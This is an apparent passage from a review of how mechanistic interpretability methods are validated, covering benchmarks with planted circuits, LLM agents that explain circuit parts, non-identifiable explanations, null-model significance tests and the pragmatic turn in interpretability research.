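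Compiled models are tidier than trained ones. Most of their weights are zero and every variable has its own axis, so a method could succeed on them only because of this tidiness. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by training a matrix to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions while matching the original model's output at every layer. For a program that sorts numbers, the compressed model was almost perfectly accurate, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's was only about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The original has a separate dimension for each position a number might move to, whereas the compressed model seemed to store the position as a single number. Compression made the model more realistic, but the program was no longer an exact answer key for it.

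### Training a network to follow a program

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, train a network from the start to follow a program's steps. Their method, strict interchange intervention training (SIIT), assigns each variable of the program H to a head or MLP in the network N. It then trains the network on three losses, added together here with weights w₁, w₂ and w₃:

w₁ · Loss(H_V(b; s), N_V(b; s)) + w₂ · Loss(y_b, N_U(b; s)) + w₃ · Loss(y_b, N(b)).

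As before, b is the base input and s the source input, and y_b is the correct answer for b. The subscript shows what is swapped, where V is a variable together with the part assigned to it, and U is a part that belongs to no variable. The first loss trains the network so that an interchange intervention on a variable's part has the effect the program predicts. The second, called strictness, penalises the network if swapping any other part changes its answer. The third is the ordinary task loss.

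A small example shows why the second loss is necessary. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2, and the network computes

y = h + u − v, with h = 3x + 2 and u = v = x.

Only h belongs to the circuit. With 1 as the base and 4 as the source, swapping h gives 14, as the program predicts. But swapping u alone changes the output from 5 to 8, even though u should have no effect. The first and third losses would not penalise this network. In practice, when Gupta and colleagues trained without strictness, parts outside the circuit often had a large effect on the output.

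The InterpBench benchmark contains 86 small transformers. Eighty-five follow programs for tasks such as removing repeated tokens, flagging spam words or checking whether numbers are prime. The other follows a simplified version of the Mary-and-John circuit.

To see how closely these models resemble ordinary ones, Gupta and colleagues trained a transformer in the usual way to compute the share of "x" tokens and compared its weight distribution with those of an SIIT model and a compiled model. The KL divergence was 0.16 for the SIIT model and 6.87 for the compiled one. This comparison covers one task, and networks with similar weight distributions can still work differently. They also ablated everything that ACDC rejected at various thresholds and measured the remaining accuracy. Averaged over five tasks, the correlation with ordinary models was 0.80 for SIIT models and 0.57 for compiled ones.

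### Very small networks and board games

If a network is small enough, researchers can test every possible circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network on XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output, which gives it 18 connections and at most 2¹⁸ = 262,144 subsets of them. A computer can run each subset on its own and list those that do the task. Researchers can use the list to check whether a method has missed any working circuit, but not to identify the mechanism.

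Board games provide a different kind of ground truth, because the rules determine the exact position after each move. A transformer can learn to play Othello from lists of moves alone, and researchers can use the true board positions as labels for a probe of its activations. They can also change the activations so that the probe outputs a different position, then check whether the model assigns more probability to moves that are legal in that position.

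The true board lets researchers check what the activations contain, but not how the model works it out. The result of that check also depends on how researchers label the squares. Suppose the network stores +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for one that belongs to the opponent. Then +1 means black on Black's turns and white on White's. A linear probe that reads only this value can separate the mover's discs from the opponent's perfectly, but it can't tell black from white across both players' turns. A probe may therefore fail just because the researchers chose different variables from the ones the network uses.

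Researchers also test SAEs on artificial activations mixed from known features, and test interpretability methods on whole language models that they have trained to have a particular hidden goal.

### How circuit-discovery methods score

Gupta and colleagues ran five methods on InterpBench's 16 main program-based models. They scored each method by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen edge from the true circuit above a randomly chosen edge from outside it. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table compares ACDC with the other methods. Its middle column shows the probability that a randomly drawn ACDC result scores higher than a randomly drawn result from the other method.

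| Compared with ACDC | Probability that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 91% | 0.00006 |
| Subnetwork probing on whole parts | 74% | 0.0004 |
| Subnetwork probing on edges | 54% | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG | 56% | 0.10 |

Subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to learn which parts or edges of a network to keep. When Conmy and colleagues compared it with ACDC on circuits that people had found, the two did about equally well. On models whose mechanism was known, ACDC did clearly better than the version of subnetwork probing that selects whole parts. ACDC and EAP-IG did best on these models, with no significant difference between them.

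The ranking may partly reflect how Gupta and colleagues made the models. They noticed very small gradients in the SIIT models, possibly because they had trained the models until every swap gave the right result. EAP and subnetwork probing rely on gradients, so both methods may do worse here than on ordinary networks. The type of built network also matters, because ACDC usually ranked edges at least as well in compiled models as in SIIT models. Testing it only on compiled models would make it look more accurate.

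### Agents that explain what the parts do

Once a method has found a circuit, someone still has to work out what each part does. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can do this. Its benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, released in June 2026, uses 84 of InterpBench's program-based circuits, with 163 parts in total. Khan and colleagues traced each part to its variable in the program, then gave it one of five role tags and a short description. In the share-of-x model, for example, the MLP is an "indicator" and the attention head an "aggregator". They left out the Mary-and-John task because an agent might remember the published analysis.

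They also built an agent called HyVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain). It receives the circuit and five examples of inputs and outputs, and works through the parts one at a time:

1. It writes and runs code to observe the part's activations or attention on various inputs.
2. It proposes a hypothesis about what the part does.
3. It designs and runs an intervention to test the hypothesis. If the result contradicts it, the agent proposes another, up to a limit of three.
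4. After the last part, it assigns the tags, describes each part and states what task the whole circuit performs.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, running HyVE on the share-of-x model, observed that the MLP's output was very different for "x" than for other tokens, which all produced nearly the same output. The agent guessed that the MLP detects "x" and tested this by swapping the MLP's outputs for "x" and another token. The model's answers changed almost exactly as if the tokens themselves had been swapped.

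Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four language models. They used two separate language model runs to score the descriptions and task statements, and took the lower of the two scores.

| Model | Correct tags | Description score | Correct task statements | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
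| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The tag scores are less impressive than they look, because a rule that tagged every MLP a "mapper" and every attention head an "aggregator" would be right 64% of the time without examining any of them. Those tags are correct for 72 of the 120 MLPs and 32 of the 43 heads. The description score, which runs from 0 to 1, is harder to do well on, and no model exceeded 0.59.

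The task statements are weak evidence about mechanisms because an agent can often guess the task from the five examples. Khan and colleagues gave Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, the same information for 31 tasks but not HyVE's fixed procedure. It stated the task correctly as often as HyVE did with the same language model (77%), but it ran an intervention in only 15 cases and never loaded the network in four. Removing HyVE's validation step lowered Gemini's task accuracy from 83% to 69%, but GPT-5.4's only from 63% to 60%. GPT-5.4 had designed the soundest tests in a sample that people rated, but about half of its code failed to run.

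### Trained networks with very small circuits

Built networks have a known mechanism because researchers chose it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI instead let training find the mechanism but forced it to be simple. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, which left about one weight in 1,000 nonzero in their sparsest models. They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks.

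For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when the rest of the network was fixed at its average values. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary dense models that predicted text equally well. When the researchers instead ablated the circuit and left the rest of the network intact, performance on the task collapsed.

One circuit decides whether to close a piece of text in Python with a single or a double quotation mark. It has only 12 nodes, such as individual neurons and attention channels, and nine connections:

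- In the first layer, one neuron is positive for both kinds of opening mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
- A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

A second circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over the whole text and checks whether the average is high enough. The same brackets give a lower average in a longer text, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a simple one. For example, if the signal is 1 at each open bracket and 0 elsewhere, a nested list with two open brackets gives an average of 0.2 after 10 tokens but 0.05 after 40, which is lower than the 0.1 that a simple list with one open bracket gives after 10. Gao and colleagues confirmed that the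 complete model makes this mistake.

This is strong evidence because the explanation predicted a failure on inputs unlike those that Gao and colleagues used to find the circuit. But they still can't check the explanation against an independently known mechanism, and they think full confidence would require a version of causal scrubbing. More complex tasks also produced less tidy circuits, in which some nodes served several purposes. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* examines single weights instead of circuits.

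The 2026 paper found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, unlike in dense models.

### Whether results carry over to ordinary networks

A method that works on an InterpBench model, which performs one task with a few parts, may fail on a language model, which performs many tasks with shared parts. Lindner and colleagues therefore call success on compiled models a minimum bar. Gupta and colleagues argue that failure is more informative, since a method that can't find a circuit in a tiny network is unlikely to find one in a large model. This is a good argument for testing on built networks, but only if the failure doesn't come from a peculiarity of how the network was built, such as unusually small gradients. Lindner and colleagues also acknowledge that some methods might depend on properties that only trained models have.

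Some evidence suggests that circuit discovery results on networks with known mechanisms carry over to ordinary language models. EAP-IG clearly beat EAP on InterpBench, as it had on ordinary models in Hanna and colleagues' tests and in MIB.

The evidence on explaining circuits is less encouraging. Khan and colleagues ran HyVE on a published circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers, and people rated HyVE's descriptions of the circuit's ten parts.

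| Model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini had the best description and task scores on the built circuits but was by far the worst on the Llama circuit. It often claimed that parts caused the answer when their activations only correlated with it. The Llama circuit includes several parts that look important but have little effect when ablated. AgenticInterpBench contains only parts that belong to the circuit, so it never tests whether an agent can recognise one that doesn't matter. Adding parts that only look important would be a simple improvement to the benchmark.

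Ten parts of one circuit are too few to rank the models. The correct roles are also less certain, because Khan and colleagues had to establish them with their own interventions. Any transfer test on an ordinary network has this problem.

Weight-sparse models offer a partial way around this problem. Gao and colleagues used a circuit in a sparse model to predict that long nested lists would mislead it. They found that such lists also mislead dense models of similar ability, which they had not analysed. This suggests a shared weakness, though different mechanisms could produce the same mistake.

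Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models together with maps, called bridges, that translate activations to and from an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect. They describe these results as preliminary, and they don't expect to build a sparse model that matches a leading language model, because sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than dense models of the same ability.

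### When the planted mechanism is not the only one

Even in a built network, the program may not describe everything that happens. SIIT controls whole heads and MLPs but not their internal workings. A head can carry a variable through where it attends, what it copies, or both, and any of these satisfies the losses. Gupta and colleagues therefore score methods only on whether they find the right heads.

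Parts outside the circuit can also contribute to the network's output. The original strictness loss swaps one outside part at a time, so it could fail to penalize two redundant parts, because each compensates when the other is swapped. Gupta and colleagues swapped a random half of the outside parts together for the models they added later, to discourage this redundancy.

Ablation gives mixed evidence about the 16 main models. Replacing a single part outside the planted circuit with its average, or with its value from another input, had almost no effect. Setting one to zero sometimes had a large effect, which could mean that the part matters or that zero is an unnatural value for it. When Gupta and colleagues replaced all the outside parts with their averages at once, accuracy on the 14 classification tasks ranged from 63 to 100%. In the share-of-x model, no output stayed within 0.05 of the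 original. The planted circuit would thus fail an ordinary faithfulness test, even in a model trained specifically to use it. Gupta and colleagues suspect that replacing so many activations at once puts the network in a state that never occurs in normal use.

Méloux and colleagues exhaustively searched an XOR network and found 85 different circuits that each did the task perfectly when run alone. If researchers had planted one of these circuits and used it as the only correct answer, they would have marked a method wrong for finding any of the other 84. In some InterpBench models, other candidate circuits have higher faithfulness scores than the planted one.

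## The view that an explanation is an estimate that records may not settle

The 85 circuits that Méloux and colleagues found in one tiny XOR network all do the task perfectly, so measuring accuracy further cannot distinguish them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, released in December 2025 and since revised, treats this as a statistical problem in which researchers estimate an explanation from a finite set of records, much as a pollster estimates support for a party from a sample of voters. It therefore recommends that researchers report how uncertain the estimate is, compare it with what the same method finds in a system that lacks the mechanism, and ask whether the records could identify a single explanation at all.

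### The salmon and the random network

The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where activity appeared to predict the emotional situation. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

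*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise on a BERT model with random weights, which has learned nothing about language. The inputs were 300 sentences from film reviews. Some directions in the model's activations correlated with whether a review was positive, at the usual 5% significance level. A probe trained on the activations also predicted this better than chance.

A correction for multiple tests would probably remove the correlations. The probe is a harder case, because a random network still passes on information about its input. A sentence with "terrible" produces different activations from one with "wonderful", and a probe can learn the difference. The probe can therefore decode sentiment from the random network, but this doesn't show that the network computes sentiment. Researchers have also obtained plausible explanations of random networks from SAEs and, as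 Sutter and colleagues showed, from nonlinear alignment maps.

### What researchers choose before they estimate

The paper describes every interpretability method by three choices, which together make up a task (μ, E, D):

- μ is a distribution over queries, which are questions about the network that have definite answers. One example is "What does the network output on this sentence if this head's activation is zero?"
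- E is the set of admissible explanations, such as all circuits or all linear probes.
- D measures how far an explanation's answer to a query is from the network's.

Let q(N) be the network's true answer to query q, and S_e(q) the answer that explanation e predicts. The risk of e is its average error over the queries:

L(e) = E_{q∼μ}[ D(q(N), S_e(q)) ].

The best explanation is the one with the lowest risk. A task is identifiable if only one explanation has the lowest risk, apart from differences that researchers have agreed to ignore, such as a rotation of the activations. Familiar scores are special cases of this risk. For example, IIA equals 1 − L(e) when μ gives every interchange intervention the same weight and D is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one.

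The paper uses these terms to separate four ways in which an explanation can fail:

- **Estimation error.** The result changes with the random seed or the sample of prompts, or it passed by chance because researchers ran many tests.
- **Misspecification.** Even the best admissible explanation fits the network poorly.
- **Non-identifiability.** Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- **Mismatch between measurement and claim.** Researchers measure one thing, such as whether a probe can decode sentiment, and claim another, such as that the network computes it.

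More records reduce estimation error but can't remove non-identifiability, which depends on what researchers ask and which answers they allow. It has two sources. The first is underspecification, where the evidence is too weak to distinguish between candidate explanations, as when many different probes fit the same activations. It then helps to restrict E, the set of allowed explanations, for instance to simple probes. The second is overdetermination, where the network contains several mechanisms that each suffice for the behaviour. Researchers then need more varied queries, especially interventions.

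### Two copies of one bit

Suppose a network copies an input bit x into two activations, h₁ and h₂, and outputs y = h₁ OR h₂. To test whether h₁ alone is a faithful circuit, researchers set h₂ to zero. The output is then h₁ OR 0, which equals x, so h₁ alone reproduces the network's output perfectly. Setting h₁ to zero instead shows that h₂ alone does too.

Records of runs without interventions can't distinguish the two circuits, because h₁, h₂ and y all equal x in every run. They can't even show that the last step is OR, since AND would produce the same records. In the earlier example of two activations that always moved together, changing one revealed how the network combined them. Here, the result depends on which change researchers make.

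| Input | Change | Output |
|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | None | 1 |
| x = 1 | h₁ to 0 | 1 |
| x = 1 | h₂ to 0 | 1 |
| x = 1 | Both to 0 | 0 |
| x = 0 | None | 0 |
| x = 0 | h₁ to 1 | 1 |
| x = 0 | h₂ to 1 | 1 |

Someone who ablated one activation at a time on x = 1 might conclude that neither matters. Ablating both switches the output off, so each had kept it on when the other was ablated. Setting either activation to 1 on x = 0 also shows its influence.

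The risk formula leads to the same conclusion. Let x be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and compare two choices of μ. One contains only the untouched run. The other gives equal weight to the untouched run and the four interventions that set h₁ or h₂ to 0 or 1. A circuit holds every activation outside it at zero, so it predicts that changing one of them has no effect.

| Circuit | Risk on untouched runs | Risk with the interventions added |
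|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| h₁ alone | 0 | 0.2 |
| h₂ alone | 0 | 0.2 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

If some explanation answers every query exactly, adding queries can shrink the set of perfect explanations but never enlarge it. It was obvious which activations to change in this network, but in a large one, a spare route may act only on certain inputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that nobody has a general way to find the interventions that would expose such a route. Wang and colleagues' completeness test has the same difficulty, since it requires finding the right subset of parts to remove.

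### Counting the explanations that fit

After finding the 85 circuits, Méloux and colleagues interpreted each one by assigning its neurons logic gates, such as AND, that matched their activations. The average circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations. They also started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that could hold the intermediate steps. They found 159 alignments with an IIA of 100%, including at least one for each algorithm.

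Wider networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced both numbers, possibly because it left less spare capacity.

These totals overstate the disagreement. They count the same algorithm in a different place as a rival explanation, and 85 circuits built from 18 connections necessarily overlap. The circuits also only had to produce the right outputs, so interventions like those in the two-copy example might eliminate many of them. The 159 alignments are stronger evidence, because they had already passed the interchange interventions.

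Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for the same problem in three small language models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The interpretability company Goodfire had shown that removing 18 neurons from a larger Qwen model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba", which is an intermediate answer in the riddle. Yavuz used questions that also have an intermediate answer and selected 12 neurons for each question. Copying in those neurons' activations from a run on the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" pushed the model towards the intermediate answer.

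With all 12 neurons, the model came to prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, whereas 12 random neurons never had this effect. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preference, so "these neurons cause the answer" would be true of the whole group and of each subset. This was more common when the model had been less sure of the right answer, although Yavuz chose the cut-off for "less sure" after seeing some of the results.

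Different circuits might be versions of one mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC to find 75 circuits for a copying task in five Pythia models, varying only how common the copied tokens were in the training data. The circuits contained different edges, but edges found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most groups of circuits kept at least 99% of their performance. They also trained small transformers to follow two rules that relied on different parts of the network. Their tests detected that difference, so insensitive tests are unlikely to explain the similarity on the copying task. They conclude that the search picks one circuit from a set of interchangeable ones.

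Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the analysis instead of the words and got a less reassuring result. Mahale searched for the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 small under 15,840 combinations of published settings, such as the type of ablation and the score to optimise. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and half of all pairs of circuits shared at most 4% of their edges. Mahale then used fixed rules to turn each circuit into a short statement about which layers carry out the computation and how widely it is spread. Two combinations gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement placed the computation in early layers, and the next most common placed it in late ones.

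Some of this disagreement comes from comparing small circuits with large ones, but when Mahale compared only the layers included in circuits of the same size, 27% of pairs still disagreed. Both results may be right, because Makou and colleagues kept the search method fixed. One method can return interchangeable circuits even if different methods return circuits that do different things, and Mahale did find almost no agreement between the circuits' functions.

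### Two algorithms for adding on a clock

Modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1, is the best-known example of one behaviour with two proposed mechanisms. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to do it with 59 numbers instead of 12. The networks usually learn to place the numbers around a circle, giving number a the coordinates (cos wa, sin wa), where w is a multiple of 2π/59.

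Zhong and colleagues describe two ways to continue. The Clock algorithm adds the angles of the two numbers, which requires multiplying their coordinates. The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers and doubles its angle. On an ordinary clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their midpoint is at 15°, and doubling that gives 30°, which is one o'clock.

The two algorithms give each possible answer c a different logit:

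Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

Both formulas are normally highest for the right answer. The extra factor in the Pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which depends on how far apart the inputs are. This distance is 0.97 for 6 + 7 on the clock face but only 0.26 for 10 + 3, although both sums equal 1. For opposite numbers such as 1 and 7, it is zero because the midpoint is the centre, so it has no direction. A network can get around this by combining several circles with different values of w.

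Zhong and colleagues attributed the Pizza algorithm to a network with constant attention and the Clock algorithm to one with ordinary attention. When they reduced the constant-attention network to a single circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its logits and the Clock formula about 75%. The complete logits distinguished the two algorithms, which the networks' top answers alone would not have done.

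In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute this interpretation. They downloaded two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained and grouped the neurons by the frequency they respond to, instead of studying them one at a time. In both networks, the inputs to such a group formed the same flat disc, with more than 99% of their variation in two directions. Activity in the supposed Clock network also depended on the distance between the two numbers, and Zhong and colleagues had treated that dependence as a sign of Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that both networks use the same algorithm and that the Clock doesn't arise naturally in practice.

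*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also finds that the two networks share an algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders when divided by several other numbers. But it acknowledges that the networks differ at a lower level.

Modular addition is therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed that networks with the same behaviour use different algorithms. But it shows that complete access to a network doesn't settle what its algorithm is, since both teams had every weight and could run the networks on every possible input. They disagree partly about which differences are large enough to make a different algorithm, and no further record can settle that.

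### Later parts that compensate for ablated ones

Overdetermination also occurs in large models, where removing one part can change what the others do. *The Hydra Effect* measured this in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport a named athlete plays. For each layer, the study calculated how much the layer's output added directly to the logit of the model's top answer. It then ablated the layer and measured how far that logit fell.

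When a layer in the middle of the network was removed, later layers made up for about 70% of the loss. If the layer contributed 2.0 directly, removing it would lower the logit by only about 0.6. Part of the compensation came from a later attention layer that contributed more than before. The rest came from late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the top answer and now lowered it less. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads in GPT-2 result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because the Chinchilla model was trained without it.

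The question of how much such a layer matters therefore has two correct answers, because the layer supplies 2.0 in a normal run but the network loses only 0.6 without it. Ranking parts by the effect of ablating them will undervalue those that the network can best replace.

Some interactions of this kind also occur without ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that layers in five of seven model families partly reverse what the previous layer wrote to the residual stream. Changing the strength of one layer's contribution changed the next layer's correction. Ablating a layer therefore removes output that the next layer would have partly reversed. GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern, so this correction can't explain the backup heads found there.

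### A substitute that gets the same outputs by another route

Researchers often study a simpler stand-in for part of a network. One such stand-in is a transcoder, a network similar to an SAE that they train to predict a layer's output from its input using only a few active features. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, a preliminary note from Anthropic, Olah (2025) shows how a transcoder can match a layer's outputs without copying its mechanism.

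The layer in the example computes the absolute value of each input separately:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ),

where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. With varied training data, the transcoder learned these same two features for each input. Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear repeatedly, in about 5% of the data. The transcoder developed a feature that recognised p as a whole and produced the entire output for it. The original layer has no such feature. The transcoder gained one because its training rewards sparsity, and a single active feature is sparser than three.

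Suppose a simplified version of the feature adds p · ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) to the transcoder's output, and no other feature is active. When the input is p, the sum x₁ + x₂ + x₃ is 3 and the first three outputs are correctly (1, 1, 1). If x₃ falls to 0.5, the layer's outputs become (1, 1, 0.5), but the transcoder's become (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). In the transcoder, x₃ affects all three outputs, although it affects only the third in the layer.

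Olah largely fixed the problem by also training the transcoder to respond to small input changes the way the layer does. In terms of the two-copy example, this adds queries that distinguish two explanations with the same outputs. Olah doesn't expect an exact match to be desirable in real models, where superposition blurs these responses. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a related failure in a toy model with a known mechanism. Transcoders that write to several later layers replaced a chain of steps with a sum of single steps but still matched the model's behaviour.

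### How to test an explanation against a null model

A null test asks whether a method finds more in the trained network than in systems known to lack the mechanism. It has four steps:

1. Choose a score T, such as a probe's accuracy on new sentences, and compute it for the trained network.
2. Create B null models, for example by giving the same architecture B different sets of random weights.
3. Repeat the whole analysis on each null model, including any training or selection of parts.
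4. Count how many null models, k, score at least as high as the trained network.

The p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

If the trained network were no different from the null models, its score would be equally likely to have any rank among all B + 1 scores. That is why the formula adds one to both the count and the total. If 3 of 100 null models score at least as high, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), which is 0.0099 for 100 null models, 0.048 for 20 and 0.091 for 10, so a test with 10 null models cannot reach the 5% level.

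Testing many parts requires more null models. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, each head would need a p-value of at most 0.05/144, which requires at least 2,879 null models.

Different null models answer different questions.

| Null model | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | Does the result depend on anything the network learned? |
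| Trained token vectors, random layers | Do the layers add anything to what the token vectors already contain? |
| One block with new random weights | Does the result depend on what that block learned? |
| Randomly rotated activations | Are the network's own axes, such as its neurons, special? |
| Shuffled labels | Could the method fit labels that have no connection to the input? |
| An earlier stage of training | Did the mechanism develop later in training? |

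Researchers need a null model that could change the score. Rotating the activations, for example, does not test an ordinary linear probe, because a probe trained on the rotated activations can learn a matching rotated direction and get the same score.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to probes, using 100 null models each time. A probe for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing at every layer of a trained BERT, but it was not significantly better than probes on random networks at any layer. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only probes on the middle layers passed. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the token vectors and remains after passing through random layers.

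A probe for the locations of places gave a more positive result. In a small Pythia model, the token vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude (R² = 0.45). This fell to 38% after the vectors passed through random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the token vectors, and by the end of the network their lead over the random layers was statistically clear. The trained layers therefore add some geographical structure, but far less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

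A control can also be too weak, as Yavuz found with questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero lowered the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. This comparison showed that the selected neurons matter, but not that they hold the answer. Replacing their activations with values from questions about other capitals tested whether they carry information about a particular capital, and the preference hardly changed. The neurons send nearly the same signal whatever the question, and the model needs that signal to answer.

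Mahale measured how often circuits from the searches disagreed with each other and compared this with the rate for random circuits of matching sizes. With all sizes compared together, the search circuits disagreed more often (73% against 68%). When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and pooled the results, the search circuits disagreed less often (27% against 42%). Large random circuits had distorted the first comparison, because a random circuit with 1,000 edges or more touches every part of GPT-2 small and so always produces the same statement.

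How surprising a result seems also depends on the assumptions of the null model. Patrawala and colleagues asked how surprising it is for two adjacent layers to write vectors with a cosine similarity below −0.1. For random vectors with 4,096 entries, such a value is about six standard deviations from the mean. When they paired real outputs of the two layers at random, typical cases were only about three standard deviations away. Both calculations assume that the layers act independently, which they don't, so Patrawala and colleagues used interventions to test whether one layer responds to the other.

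To estimate how precisely an explanation is known, which a null test doesn't do, researchers can resample their prompts, repeat the analysis and report how often each edge appears. This measures estimation error but can miss non-identifiability. In the two-copy network, a search that always tries removing h₂ first would return h₁ alone from every sample, so the result would look stable even though h₂ alone is just as faithful. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends reporting the whole set of explanations that fit, or at least saying that more than one fits the evidence.

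### Objections and replies

A realist would object that a network does implement some particular algorithm, whether or not researchers can tell which. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* doesn't deny this, but replies that finding the true algorithm requires evidence that singles it out, which is what identifiability means. The two-copy network supports both sides, since there is a fact about how it works and the right interventions reveal it. Modular addition is harder for the realist, because two teams described the same weights at different levels, and the realist first has to say which level the true algorithm belongs to.

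Others would settle ties by choosing the simplest explanation. The paper accepts simplicity as a way to restrict E but points out that it often leaves a tie. In the two-copy network, h₁ alone and h₂ alone are equally simple. Méloux and colleagues likewise found that sparsity could not single out one explanation, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different account. Simplicity can also favour the wrong answer. Both of the smallest faithful circuits in the two-copy network leave out a working part, and in Olah's example the preference for sparsity produced the false feature. Simplicity is a reasonable way to choose which explanation to test first, but that explanation still has to be tested.

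Interpretability may also need better methods more than it needs statistics. The paper replies that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines and limits on what a probe can fit, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. That is true of those examples, but the objection still partly holds. Olah found his fix by thinking about how a transcoder can go wrong, and calculating a p-value would not have led him to it. Researchers can use the statistical framework to describe why the fix works, but not to determine which new query to add, which is the hard part in a large network.

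Pragmatists don't mind if several explanations fit, as long as the one they have is useful. Méloux and colleagues consider this view defensible. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* largely shares it, but adds that a test of usefulness also needs a null model and a measure of uncertainty. Whether the choice between explanations matters depends on the use. In the two-copy network, h₁ alone always predicts the output correctly, but ablating h₁ fails to switch the output off whenever x = 1.

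## The view that an explanation should be judged by its use

Pragmatists think researchers should judge explanations by their use. Researchers can rarely look up the true mechanism of a trained network, but they can measure whether a method helped them do something. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, makes the fullest case for this view. It came from people who had worked on the older programme, including Arthur Conmy, who introduced ACDC, and Neel Nanda, who had studied illusory swaps in GPT-2 small.

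The team originally aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely. It now considers that goal far out of reach, partly because SAEs still leave large reconstruction errors and partly because later layers compensate for ablated ones, which makes the results of interventions harder to interpret. It thinks the useful findings of recent years came from very incomplete understanding. The team doesn't want ambitious reverse engineering to stop, but thinks researchers should judge it by its results on tasks, as they would any other approach.

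For much of 2024, the team tried to lower the reconstruction error of its SAEs at a given level of sparsity. An error of zero would have been excellent, but nobody could say what researchers would gain from reducing it from 20% to 15%, for example. Results on a task are clearer, because researchers can check whether a probe detects harmful requests in new data. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recalls learning little in the first half of 2024 and much more once the team asked what SAEs could be used for.

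### Choosing a proxy task

The team ultimately cares about future AI systems, which it can't study yet. It therefore chooses a long-term aim, which it calls a North Star, and then a proxy task that researchers can try on a current model and score objectively. To decide whether a proxy is good enough, the team asks whether success on it would make them more confident of progress towards the aim.

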